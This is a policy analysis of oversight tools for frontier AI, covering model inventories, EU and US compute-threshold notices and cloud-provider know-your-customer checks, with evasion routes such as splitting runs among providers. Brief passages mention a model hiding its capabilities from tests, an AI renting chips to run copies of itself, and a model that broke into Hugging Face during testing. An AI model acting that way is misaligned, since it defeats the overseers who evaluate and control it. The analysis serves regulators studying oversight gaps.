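An entry's validation dates show when the model was reviewed by people who can judge it objectively. They examine its design and assumptions, compare its outputs with what happened, and monitor it as conditions change. The regulators call this critical scrutiny "effective challenge", and the Federal Reserve says it requires expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. Validation generally comes before a model's first use. If a bank urgently needs a model before then, it can limit the model's use or monitor it more closely until validation is complete.

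Federal banking law gives examiners broad power to examine a bank's affairs, including its internal records, so they can inspect its model inventory without waiting for the bank to send it. Because this power does not come from the guidance, the 2026 changes leave it intact, but they weaken the standard against which examiners can judge what they find. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the new guidance, although they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the handbook booklet on the subject.

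The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, so it does not cover a bank's use of a frontier model, though the regulators still expect banks to apply suitable controls of their own. The OCC said in April that the regulators planned to ask for information on how banks use such AI.

### An inventory for a frontier developer

Neither kind of inventory was designed for a company that builds frontier models. The table below is an invented example of what such a company might record about three models. An agent here is a model that carries out tasks by operating software itself, and a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training.

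| Model | Computation used | Capability tests | Who has access | Permissions given to agents | Safeguards switched off for testing | Where the weights are stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: released | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Biology and cyberattack tests finished before release | The public; 12 laboratories have a version that refuses fewer biology questions | Can browse the web and run code on customers' systems | None since release | Two company data centres and three that a cloud provider runs |
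| B: internal only | 8 × 10^26 FLOP | Cyberattack tests finished; biology tests half done | 600 employees | Can edit the company's code and start small training runs; cannot change monitoring software | Refusal of cyberattack requests, for one team of testers, November 3–14, on machines with no internet connection | One company data centre; nine people can copy them |
| C: in training | 4 × 10^26 FLOP so far; 2 × 10^27 planned | Short tests on a checkpoint every two weeks; the latest did better than A at cyberattacks | 35 employees | None | None to switch off: safety training has not begun | One rented data centre; checkpoints also go to a second site |

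Rows B and C contain most of what a catastrophic-risk regulator could not find in a public registry. They would also help the company itself, for example when it writes the summaries of internal-use risk that SB 53 requires. Existing inventories have only some of the columns:

| Column | Federal inventory | 2011 bank inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used | No | No |
| Capability tests | Partly: whether the agency tested a high-impact use | Partly: validation dates and whether the model works properly |
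| Who has access | Partly: the bureau responsible | Partly: actual or expected use |
| Permissions given to agents | No | Partly: restrictions on use |
| Safeguards switched off for testing | Partly: waivers, in a separate record | Partly: exceptions to policy |
| Where the weights are stored | No | No |

Federal waivers are the closest match for the safeguards column. A Chief AI Officer can waive a required safeguard for a high-impact use after a written risk assessment, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Even when an agency keeps the use secret, OMB requires it to publish how many requirements it has waived. A similar rule would let a developer disclose that it had switched off a safeguard without describing a sensitive test. The deadline would have to be much shorter than 30 days, though, because the test of model B lasted less than two weeks.

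Under the 2011 bank guidance, an inventory entry could also list a model's components, including other models. A similar column would be useful in an AI developer's inventory. If the developer had trained model C partly on text that model B generated, staff who found a fault in B could see from the column that they should check C for the same fault.

Row A probably needs splitting. The 2011 guidance called for a separate entry for any variation of a model that warranted its own validation, linked to the other variations. By that test, the version for the 12 laboratories should have its own row, because results from the public version would not show how much the laboratory version helps with biology. The IRS had no clear rule of this kind. One of its tools began as a way to select tax returns for research audits, and two other units later used it to select audits for suspected noncompliance.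 The IRS used a single entry for all of these uses. GAO thought they were separate uses with separate risks, but IRS officials disagreed.

Some federal exemptions would leave serious gaps in a developer's inventory if the developer copied them. Much of what a frontier developer does with an unfinished model could count as research, so a research exemption might remove model C from the list. Writing code is one of the twenty common uses that agencies can report in bulk, but at a frontier developer, an agent that writes code may be helping to build the next model.

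### What carries over

The data in existing inventories would be of little use to a catastrophic-risk regulator. The practices used to keep them are more valuable, starting with naming an owner for each model. Under the 2011 bank guidance, the owner was accountable for a model's use and had to report new or changed models promptly. Responsibilities were unclear at the Small Business Administration, and GAO recommended that it define who does what. Owners can still forget or hide a model, so someone should compare the inventory with records kept for other purposes. IRS staff, for example, tested keyword searches of contracts to find unlisted AI. A frontier developer could check its inventory against its computing bills, since a large training run is hard to hide from whoever pays for the chips.

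AI developers could also rank their models by risk, but they would need different criteria from those that federal agencies and banks use now. Federal agencies consider how much a decision depends on the AI, and banks consider the size of the business that depends on the model and the purpose it serves. Model C would rank low on both tests because nobody uses it yet. A developer would need to rank models by what they can do, what they have permission to do, and how much harm a thief could cause with the weights. The experience of federal agencies also suggests that a team should not have the final say on a model's ranking if a high ranking would delay the team's work.

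Independent validation is probably the most valuable of the three habits, but a developer could not copy the banks' methods. A bank can compare a year of predicted loan defaults with the defaults that occurred. Catastrophes are too rare for that, so a developer has to rely on capability tests, which may understate what a model can do. A developer can still copy the division of roles by having people who did not build the model review it and by giving control staff the authority to restrict its use, as the FDIC text does. It can also copy the timing by validating a model before first use. For model B, that would have meant finishing the biology tests before 600 employees had access.

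## Notification when training passes a compute threshold

Compute-threshold notification uses the developer's estimate of training compute, which is available before training begins, when no test can yet show what the finished model will be able to do. In the invented inventory above, for example, the developer of model C knew before training that it planned to use 2 × 10^27 operations.

The EU has such a rule in force. None of the American state laws requires a notice when a run passes their threshold.

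### Why regulators count operations

A developer has a good estimate of how much computation a very large training run will use before it starts, because it has to reserve thousands of chips and pay for them for weeks or months. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) gives several reasons why computation became a reasonable stand-in for capability: people can measure it, detect it and deny it to others, and a small number of companies make the chips. Models' ability to predict text has also improved at a fairly regular rate as developers used more computation. But officials can't tell from this trend when a model becomes able to help someone make a pathogen, so any particular threshold is partly a guess.

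A threshold also spares small developers without a regulator having to examine their models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model with 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of euros, which most universities and start-ups could not afford.

Counting training operations also has an advantage over testing, because a model that detects a test may hide what it can do but cannot change how many operations its developer used.

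For the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, engineers use a simple approximation:

training computation in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 operations, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the parameter count in the formula should be the number used, not the total.

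Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The run's total compute would be nearly twice the EU threshold and less than a fifth of the American one. It would pass the EU threshold of 10^25 after about 8.3 trillion tokens, a little over halfway through. A model of the same size would need about 83 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold of 10^26.

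An official who knew the two inputs could check a developer's figure with simple arithmetic. Many developers keep both inputs secret, but the EU requires developers to include them in technical documentation, which the AI Office can request.

### The EU procedure

Under the EU AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *Article 51* of the Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

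Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the company must then notify the Commission within two weeks of when the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". In the example, the company knew from its plan for 15 trillion tokens that the run would pass 10^25, so the two weeks would start around when it settled the plan, possibly months before the run reached the threshold. The Act's explanatory preamble, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, also ties the notice to this earlier date. The company sends the notice to a dedicated email address and must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which might be only a page of arithmetic.

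With the notice, the company may argue that its model is an exception. It could submit test results showing that the model falls well short of the most advanced ones, for instance because the training data were poor. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the company. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a weak objection does not delay them.

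The Commission can also designate a model that falls below 10^25 or that nobody has notified it about. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* lists criteria that include the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission says autonomy or tool use can be decisive, which could matter for a fairly small model that works well as an agent. A provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

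Officials can designate a model only if someone notices it. Since developers below the threshold send no notice, officials will mostly have to find such models from public evidence, so they are more likely to find those already on the market. The panel first met only shortly before enforcement began in August 2026, a year after the duties started to apply.

### The missing list

Article 52 also requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date. Secondary websites conflict on whether this list exists, but the Commission's pages suggest that it had not published one by autumn 2026.

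The Commission's online copy of Article 52, as it stood in October 2026, linked to guidelines but not to a list of models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* tells providers where to send a notice but has no such list either. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published when the AI Office was about to gain its enforcement powers, announced a list of more than 180 organisations that had signed a code on labelling AI-generated content, but mentioned no list of models with systemic risk. In September the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, a German trade article.

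The AI Office probably has its own working list of models with systemic risk. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on August 24, 2026, and asked additional questions of providers whose models carry systemic risk. To decide who got the additional questions, the office must have had some view of which models belong in that class. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, says that more than 30 companies received requests and that the Commission did not publish their names in full.

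Article 52 protects trade secrets, which could justify leaving an unannounced model off the list. Trade secrecy seems unlikely to justify leaving out models that anyone in Europe can pay to use. The lack of a public list also makes compliance harder to check. With one, a researcher who estimated that a model had passed 10^25 FLOP could look for it on the list and alert the AI Office if it was missing.

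### The American reporting rule

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Using the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950 that lets the government direct and survey industry for national defence, it told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were developing, or planned to develop, models above 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the threshold was 10^23. The reports would cover:

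- current and planned training, and how the company protected it from attack;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they were protected;
- the results of adversarial tests for dangerous capabilities.

The order also required owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second to report each cluster's location and total computing power. At that speed, a cluster would finish a training run of 10^26 operations in under twelve days, although real training runs are much slower.

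In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to turn this into a quarterly survey, in which a company would report whether it had done any of the listed activities or planned to within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the department never finalized the rule.

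Like the EU's notice, the plan had the weakness of relying on companies to identify themselves. But the cluster reports gave officials a second source of information. If a company had reported a huge new cluster but no large training run, officials could have asked why.

### What officials learn from a notice

The AI Office would learn from an EU notice that the example model exists, who is building it, roughly how large it is and when training will pass the threshold. But it would not learn whether the model can help with a cyberattack, how many employees already use early versions, or whether anyone has tried to steal the weights. The Act's other duties on models with systemic risk cover some of this.

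A company that contests the classification has to give the Commission more information than one that accepts it, because it must support its objection with evidence of what the model can do. The AI Office will therefore tend to receive the most detailed early evidence about the least worrying models.

The office could narrow this gap by responding to every notice with a standard set of questions, much as the Commerce Department planned to do. The office has already written questions about systemic risk for the August requests. A developer might object that most of its duties have not yet begun because the model is not on the market, and the wording of the Act partly supports this.

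### Where the threshold fails

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that training thresholds work only if advanced models require large clusters that someone monitors and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Recent changes in how developers build models have weakened both conditions, probably the second more than the first.

The oldest problem with compute thresholds is that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between computation and danger keeps changing. At the rate that McKernon and colleagues cited, a developer in December 2026 could match a 10^25 FLOP model from August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force, with about a tenth of the computation.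 The developer would have no duty to notify anyone.

Reinforcement learning makes the computation harder to count. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, and the developer adjusts it to favour whatever led to success. The formula above is a poor guide here because the model also uses computation to write the attempts, at about 2 operations per parameter for each token. Writing 10 trillion tokens of attempts would add 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the example model, not counting the computation used to learn from them. The laws do cover later training. Article 51 refers to the "cumulative" amount, and Huxiu notes that SB 53 adds retraining to the total. But a model could pass a threshold during this later stage, when staff may already be using it.

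Some proposed international treaties would separately limit training after the main run. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. One of the four would ban any model above 10^24 FLOP and would also ban more than 10^23 FLOP of such training. The four thresholds for an outright ban range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference, so people who want strict limits evidently do not agree on how much computation is dangerous.

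A model's abilities also depend on how much computation it uses during inference, when the model runs. A user can have it reason for longer, or generate a hundred answers and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed existing threshold rules and found none that attaches a duty to inference. It suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that uses more computation during inference. The figures are illustrative rather than experimental, but the direction of the effect is well established.

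*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* concludes that any measure of performance should include inference, which is sensible but hard to turn into a trigger for notices. A developer's total inference depends mostly on how many customers it has, so a weak but popular chatbot could use more than a dangerous model with fifty users. Computation per task would be a better guide, but the user often chooses it long after the developer has filed a notice. The cost gives some protection, since anyone who wants a hundred times the inference has to pay for it each time.

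Distillation moves abilities into a smaller model by training it to imitate a larger one. A 20-billion-parameter model that learned from 2 trillion tokens of the example model's output would need only 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP for its own training, about a fortieth of the EU threshold. The Commission's guidelines cover this case. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, explains that a developer that distils a model above 10^23 FLOP must also count the computation behind the original. The blog describes this as a test of whether the small model is a general-purpose model. If the AI Office counts the same way at 10^25 FLOP, the small model would exceed that threshold too. The rule works best when one company makes both models, because a company that distils a competitor's model probably doesn't know how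 much computation went into it.

The EU treats fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a particular purpose, much more leniently. Someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation, which is 6 × 10^24 FLOP for the example model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, or 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP here. A team could therefore fine-tune the model on hazardous biology with less than a thirtieth of the computation that would trigger these duties. The registry that McKernon and colleagues proposed would cover such a model because it sets a lower threshold for dangerous specialisms.

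Developers can also spread a training run over many smaller clusters. The thresholds still apply to the total compute across all clusters, but a hidden run becomes harder to find. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that such training produces, though it notes that a competent adversary might evade the providers. This problem matters little for a large company that files honest notices.

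### Models that never reach the market

The gap for unreleased models comes from the law itself, so better counting would not close it. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Huxiu argues that the Act was written with a finished product in mind, which left a structural hole. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was in internal testing at the time.

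Two features of the rules narrow this gap. A company that intends to release a model in Europe must send its notice as soon as it knows that training will pass the threshold, even though release may be many months away. The European Commission also counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the model is used in processes essential to providing a product or service to others, or if its use affects people's rights in the EU. A model that writes most of the code for a company's commercial chatbot might well qualify.

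A model that only helps researchers design its successor is a harder case, because its developer could say that this is research and that it has not decided whether to release anything. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Until it does, a cautious company will notify, but a less cautious one, which a regulator would rather hear from, has an argument for waiting.

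### Whether to raise or lower the threshold

The European Commission says the 10^25 threshold is "currently under review". According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), France and Germany had pushed to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. According to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), by April 2026 tens of models looked likely to pass the threshold within months, but the Commission had not committed to changing it.

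Computation is getting cheaper, so more companies pass 10^25 with models that are nowhere near the best, which is a reason to raise the threshold. Algorithms are also improving, so a given dangerous ability takes less computation each year, which is a reason to lower it. Whether to raise or lower it depends on what the threshold is for. The EU's class consists of models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so its threshold has to rise as the best models improve. A catastrophic-risk regulator doesn't have that reason to raise the threshold, because a model that can help a novice make a nerve agent is just as dangerous after better models come out.

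On that view, the Commission would do better to keep 10^25 as the threshold for notices and use a higher figure, or capability tests, for the more demanding duties. A notice takes little work, and even fifty a year would not overwhelm an office that can read and file them. The European Commission says it could add thresholds as well as move the existing one. Its research centre has been working on other ways to classify models, and JRC (2025) published six outside experts' reports on the subject, including one about training computation.

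### Putting the duties on the company

Some of these problems would disappear if the law covered companies instead of individual models. It could require any developer that spends more than a set sum on AI research each year to report on all its significant models, including unreleased ones. The developer could not avoid the law by stopping a run at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP or by distilling a large model into a small one. Much of what a regulator wants to know also concerns the company as a whole, such as how well it guards its weights and who can switch off its monitoring software.

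The approach would miss a small team with unusually efficient methods, and anyone who fine-tunes a freely available model or steals one. If the financial test uses revenue, as in SB 53 and similar laws, it could also miss a new company that has raised billions from investors but has no revenue. At the Commission's 2024 prices, a training run at 10^26 operations would have cost hundreds of millions of euros, which the best-funded start-ups could afford before they sold anything. A test based on spending would cover them.

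The American state laws impose their heavier duties only on developers that meet both a computation test and a revenue test, so they have the gaps of both. A law that applied to developers meeting either test would miss fewer of them, but it would also cover large companies whose models pose little danger. Those companies would need a way to be excused, like the EU's rebuttal.

Rules that apply to companies would not by themselves tell an official that a particular training run is about to start. Covered companies would still have to report their runs, and a compute threshold is a convenient way to define which runs are large enough to report. The threshold would then determine when a company files. A mistake in setting it would do less harm, because the regulator would already know the company and could ask about everything else it was training.

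### Threshold notices against the six questions

The EU column below covers only the notice under Article 52. The American column describes the survey as the Commerce Department planned it in 2024.

| Question | EU notice | Planned American survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who is developing? | Yes, if the company intends to put the model on the EU market | Yes, along with the owners of the largest clusters |
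| What can the model do? | No, unless the company contests the classification | Partly: results of the company's own adversarial tests |
| Where does it run and who uses it? | No | Partly: locations of large clusters and who holds the weights, but not the users |
| How well do safeguards and security hold? | No | Partly: the company's account of its security, and its test results |
| What has gone wrong? | No | No, unless a test or a follow-up question brought it out |
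| Does the answer come in time to act? | Yes for a planned release: within two weeks of knowing that the run will pass 10^25. Perhaps never for a research model | Yes for the existence of a run: up to six months ahead. Test results would come later |

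## Customer identification by cloud providers

A developer that does not report a large training run may still have to rent the chips for it. The cloud provider knows who is paying, how many chips the customer has and for how long, so it could tell officials about the run. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules would require cloud providers to collect this information properly and give some of it to officials.

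The United States proposed a customer-identification rule for AI training in 2024 but appears never to have finished it. Since November 2026, a US export-control rule has required data centres abroad to check whether Chinese companies are using their American chips.

### From bank accounts to chips

When a newly formed company applies for an account at an American bank, the bank first confirms that the company exists. It then looks for the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company, because criminals often hide behind shell companies. The bank also rates the company's risk and investigates further if the rating is high. Once the account is open, the bank monitors the transactions and reports any that look suspicious to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury.

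Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, adapted each step for companies that rent out AI chips:

| Step | What the cloud provider would do |
|---|---|
| Identity | Collect the customer's proof of incorporation, address, directors and tax number, and check them against government registries |
| Beneficial owner | Record each owner's name, nationality, date of birth and home address; ask about anyone to whom the customer sublets chips |
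| Risk rating | Compare the customer with a profile that the government defines, which might include unclear funding, ties to a country of concern, or a request for far more computing power than today's best models needed |
| Monitoring | Look for customers that use more than they said they would, or that said they would run a model but seem to be training one |
| Report | Tell the government about customers that fit the high-risk profile, and keep records of whom it accepted and refused |

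The largest difference from banking is how many customers the provider checks. Banks have to identify everyone who opens an account, while Egan and Heim would have cloud providers check only customers whose total use approaches a compute threshold. They suggested initially setting the threshold around the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. That would have covered a handful of developers in 2023 and would cover many more today unless officials had raised it.

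*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a larger role for providers. A provider could refuse access to its chips until the developer proved that it had notified the government of its training run. It could also compare the developer's account of the run with its own records, and slow or stop the job if they did not match. A provider can cut off access to rented chips at any time, whereas exported chips are hard to recover.

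Egan and Heim also mention that an AI model might try to rent chips itself, perhaps to run copies of itself. An identity check would force the model to find or invent a legal entity. But running a few copies takes far fewer chips than training a frontier model, so a scheme that checks only the largest customers would probably miss such a model.

### The 2024 proposal

The American proposal began as a measure against hackers. On January 19, 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, ordering the Commerce Department to propose rules for American providers of "infrastructure as a service" (rented servers, storage and networks). The rules would make them verify the identity of their foreign customers. The department asked for comments that September, but no rule followed, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). President Biden's 2023 order on AI then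 added duties for foreign resellers and a requirement to report foreign customers who train large models.

The department combined the two orders in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule published on January 29. According to the National Law Review, the proposal would also have let the department restrict or ban access for particular foreign people or whole countries.

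If a Brazilian start-up rented American servers through a reseller in Portugal, the reseller would have to identify the start-up, and the American provider would have to make sure that it did. If the start-up wanted to train a large model, the reseller or provider would also have to report it. An American start-up that rented the same servers for the same purpose would not appear in any report.

The proposal would have required cloud providers to report transactions that "could result in the training of a large AI model" whose abilities might help with malicious cyber activity (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024). Heim and colleagues put the threshold at 10^26 operations. A model's usefulness for making a biological weapon would not have triggered a report.

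Comments closed on April 29, 2024, and the department does not appear to have issued a final rule by late 2026. When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he removed the original basis for the training report. The revocation did not affect his own 2021 order, so the department could probably still finish the part of the rule on identifying foreign customers.

### Controls on remote access to chips

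Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy advanced American chips could often rent them in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. The bureau repeated that view in 2014.

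The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows the exception. Anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Officials review each application individually. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who owns or controls their customers. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays.

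Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and that the bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips. Data centres that already served them have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

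The licence duty begins above 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so 750 such chips reach the limit. At 40% of full speed, they would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model in American state laws. The rule therefore covers much smaller customers than a frontier-safety rule would, but only if they have ties to the listed countries.

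Another export rule, published in January (Federal Register, 2026), sets conditions for exporting certain advanced chips to China, including that the company receiving them must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. American officials would probably find it hard to tell how well a data centre in China carries out these checks.

The Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June 2026, would allow but not require cloud providers to report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Providers would therefore decide whether to report their own customers, who may pay them very large amounts.

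All these measures are meant to keep computing power away from China. A catastrophic-risk regulator could still draw on some of the practices and staff they create, since data centre operators who can trace a customer's owners for export controls could also do so for safety. But none of the measures covers a company in California that trains a dangerous model on chips in Virginia.

### What a provider sees of a frontier run

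Cloud companies generally bill for AI chips by the hour, so they can estimate a customer's computation from its bill. Take the same chip, with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second. In practice chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that the customer gets 40% of the top speed, or 4 × 10^14 operations per second. A run of 10^26 operations then needs:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

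On 100,000 chips this takes about 29 days. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the bill is about $139 million. Any provider would notice an order this large, and would often know about it before training began, because large customers tend to specify total computing power in their contracts.

The customer could hide the size of the job by dividing it among five providers, either by using all five at once or by moving a partly trained model from one to the next:

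| Arrangement | Chips at each provider | Time at each | Chip-hours at each | Operations each could count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 100,000 | 29 days | 69 million | 10^26 |
| Five at once | 20,000 | 29 days | 14 million | 2 × 10^25 |
| Five in turn | 100,000 | 6 days | 14 million | 2 × 10^25 |

If a customer split a training run at the American threshold evenly among five cloud providers, each provider would see only a fifth of the threshold amount. Some bank customers do the same with cash, which is called structuring. American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so these customers split their money into smaller amounts across several days or banks. Congress eventually made structuring a crime.

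Each way of dividing the run would leave different evidence. If the five providers worked in turn, each would briefly see a customer using 100,000 chips, which is suspicious regardless of the total computation. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to measure the rate of computation as well as the total. If the providers worked at the same time, their chips would have to exchange updates throughout the run, which could show up in the traffic that providers already meter in and out of their data centres. Lowering the reporting threshold to 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, would also help because all five would have to report.

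Someone would then have to add the five reports together. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information with one another, but American antitrust law may restrict this, so they ask the government to publish guidance on what is allowed. Having every provider report to the same government office might be simpler. Either way, the reports could be added together only if they identified the same customer. A developer that used five shell companies would look like five unrelated customers unless the providers had found the companies' common owner. Finding common owners may be the most important use of beneficial-ownership checks for AI oversight.

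An official with good reports would learn who was behind the run, which data centres it used and roughly how large it was, possibly weeks before it started. The reports would not cover what the model could do, whether its safeguards worked or whether anything had gone wrong.

### Telling training from other use

Billing records set an upper limit on the computing a customer could have used for training, and they are hard for customers to falsify. Someone who bought only a million chip-hours from a provider cannot have trained a model of 10^26 operations there. But a bill for 69 million chip-hours doesn't prove that the customer trained a frontier model, because they might have trained fifty smaller models or run a popular chatbot.

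Providers can narrow down what a customer is running from data they collect to keep their machines working, such as power use and traffic between computers. Some also record how busy each chip's processor and memory are. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic among them and little contact with the internet. A chatbot, by contrast, has to exchange data with its users, and its workload rises and falls with demand. A customer could disguise a training run, but it would probably run more slowly.

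Heim and colleagues judge that providers could probably recognise large training runs this way, but the experimental evidence is weaker. They cite a classifier, trained on data from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips, that could tell ten model architectures apart with 95% accuracy. Identifying architectures is a different task from distinguishing training from inference. The researchers who trained the classifier also produced most of the labelled examples themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to fool it.

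A classifier that identifies frontier training runs with 95% accuracy would still produce many false alarms. If a provider has 1,000 large jobs a year and ten of them are frontier training runs, the classifier would flag nine or ten of the real runs and about fifty other jobs. The provider could reduce false alarms by first excluding customers who bought too few chip-hours for a frontier run, then asking the remaining flagged customers what they were doing before reporting anyone.

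Changes since 2024 in how models are trained have probably made training harder to distinguish from inference. Reinforcement learning can look like inference because the model runs inference to generate its attempts at tasks. If those tasks involve browsing the web, a lack of internet traffic is no longer a reliable sign of training either.

A provider normally cannot tell what data a customer is using, because it does not inspect the customer's files. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually help. A protected area of the chip could certify one fact about a job, such as whether the developer had run a particular safety test, and reveal nothing else. They say developers and providers have yet to prove the technique in normal commercial use.

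This blind spot matters most for biology. The Biden order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models. On the chips in the example, a run of that size takes about 69,000 chip-hours, or 29 days on 100 chips, and costs about $139,000. Many ordinary customers spend as much, so a provider that sees only the bill and the power use has no good reason to single out this run.

### Who would escape the check

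Developers with their own data centres, such as Google, have no outside provider to check them. Heim and colleagues would apply the same record-keeping duties to companies that supply their own computing power, so that they could not avoid the rules by saying they have no customer. But a company's report on itself would add little to the compute-threshold notice it would already have to file. Heim and colleagues recognise this and suggest inspections, whistleblower schemes and possibly licences for large data centres.

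The problem is almost as serious when the provider is a close partner of the developer. When Heim and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had close financial ties with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon. A provider that profits from its partner's progress has a reason to overlook a missing notice. Many of the most capable developers therefore can't be checked independently by their providers, and a regulator would probably learn more from KYC about newcomers than about the companies it already knows.

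A rule that applies only to American cloud companies does not cover foreign providers. The November 2026 export rule partly solves this by attaching duties to the chips, wherever they are. It would not help with smuggled chips or chips made without American technology. A customer could also try to stay below the rule's limit by using several data centres. The rule adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres that share work as a single network, but five unrelated operators might each provide slightly fewer than 750 chips and need no licence.

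Intermediaries can hide the real user by renting chips and subletting them, or by opening an account for someone else. The 2024 proposal covered foreign resellers, and Egan and Heim would ask large customers about subletting. A provider still has to rely partly on what the customer tells it. Banks have the same problem, and shell companies have hampered FinCEN's enforcement despite its far greater experience.

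The exemption for American customers is the easiest gap to close and may be the most important. Several of the biggest known developers of frontier models are American, and an accident at one of them would be as serious as one at a foreign company. Heim and colleagues recommend extending the checks to domestic customers who use frontier-scale computing power. Under Biden's order, those developers would have reported their own training runs, and officials could have checked the reports against the cloud providers' records.

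### Privacy, cost and the record of the banks

Customers choose a cloud provider partly because they trust it not to look at their work. Egan and Heim compare the potential conflict over privacy to the FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple, and expect industry to strongly oppose any rule that significantly affects privacy. They therefore propose relying on contracts, chip-hours and the layout of the rented machines, which a provider can check without reading code or data. Heim and colleagues add that a provider could keep the detailed records itself and report only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

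These answers are fairly convincing for a scheme limited to the largest customers. They are weaker if providers must analyse the activity of individual chips, because some of that information could reveal details of the customer's data, as Heim and colleagues acknowledge. Owners' home addresses and dates of birth would also need protection from theft.

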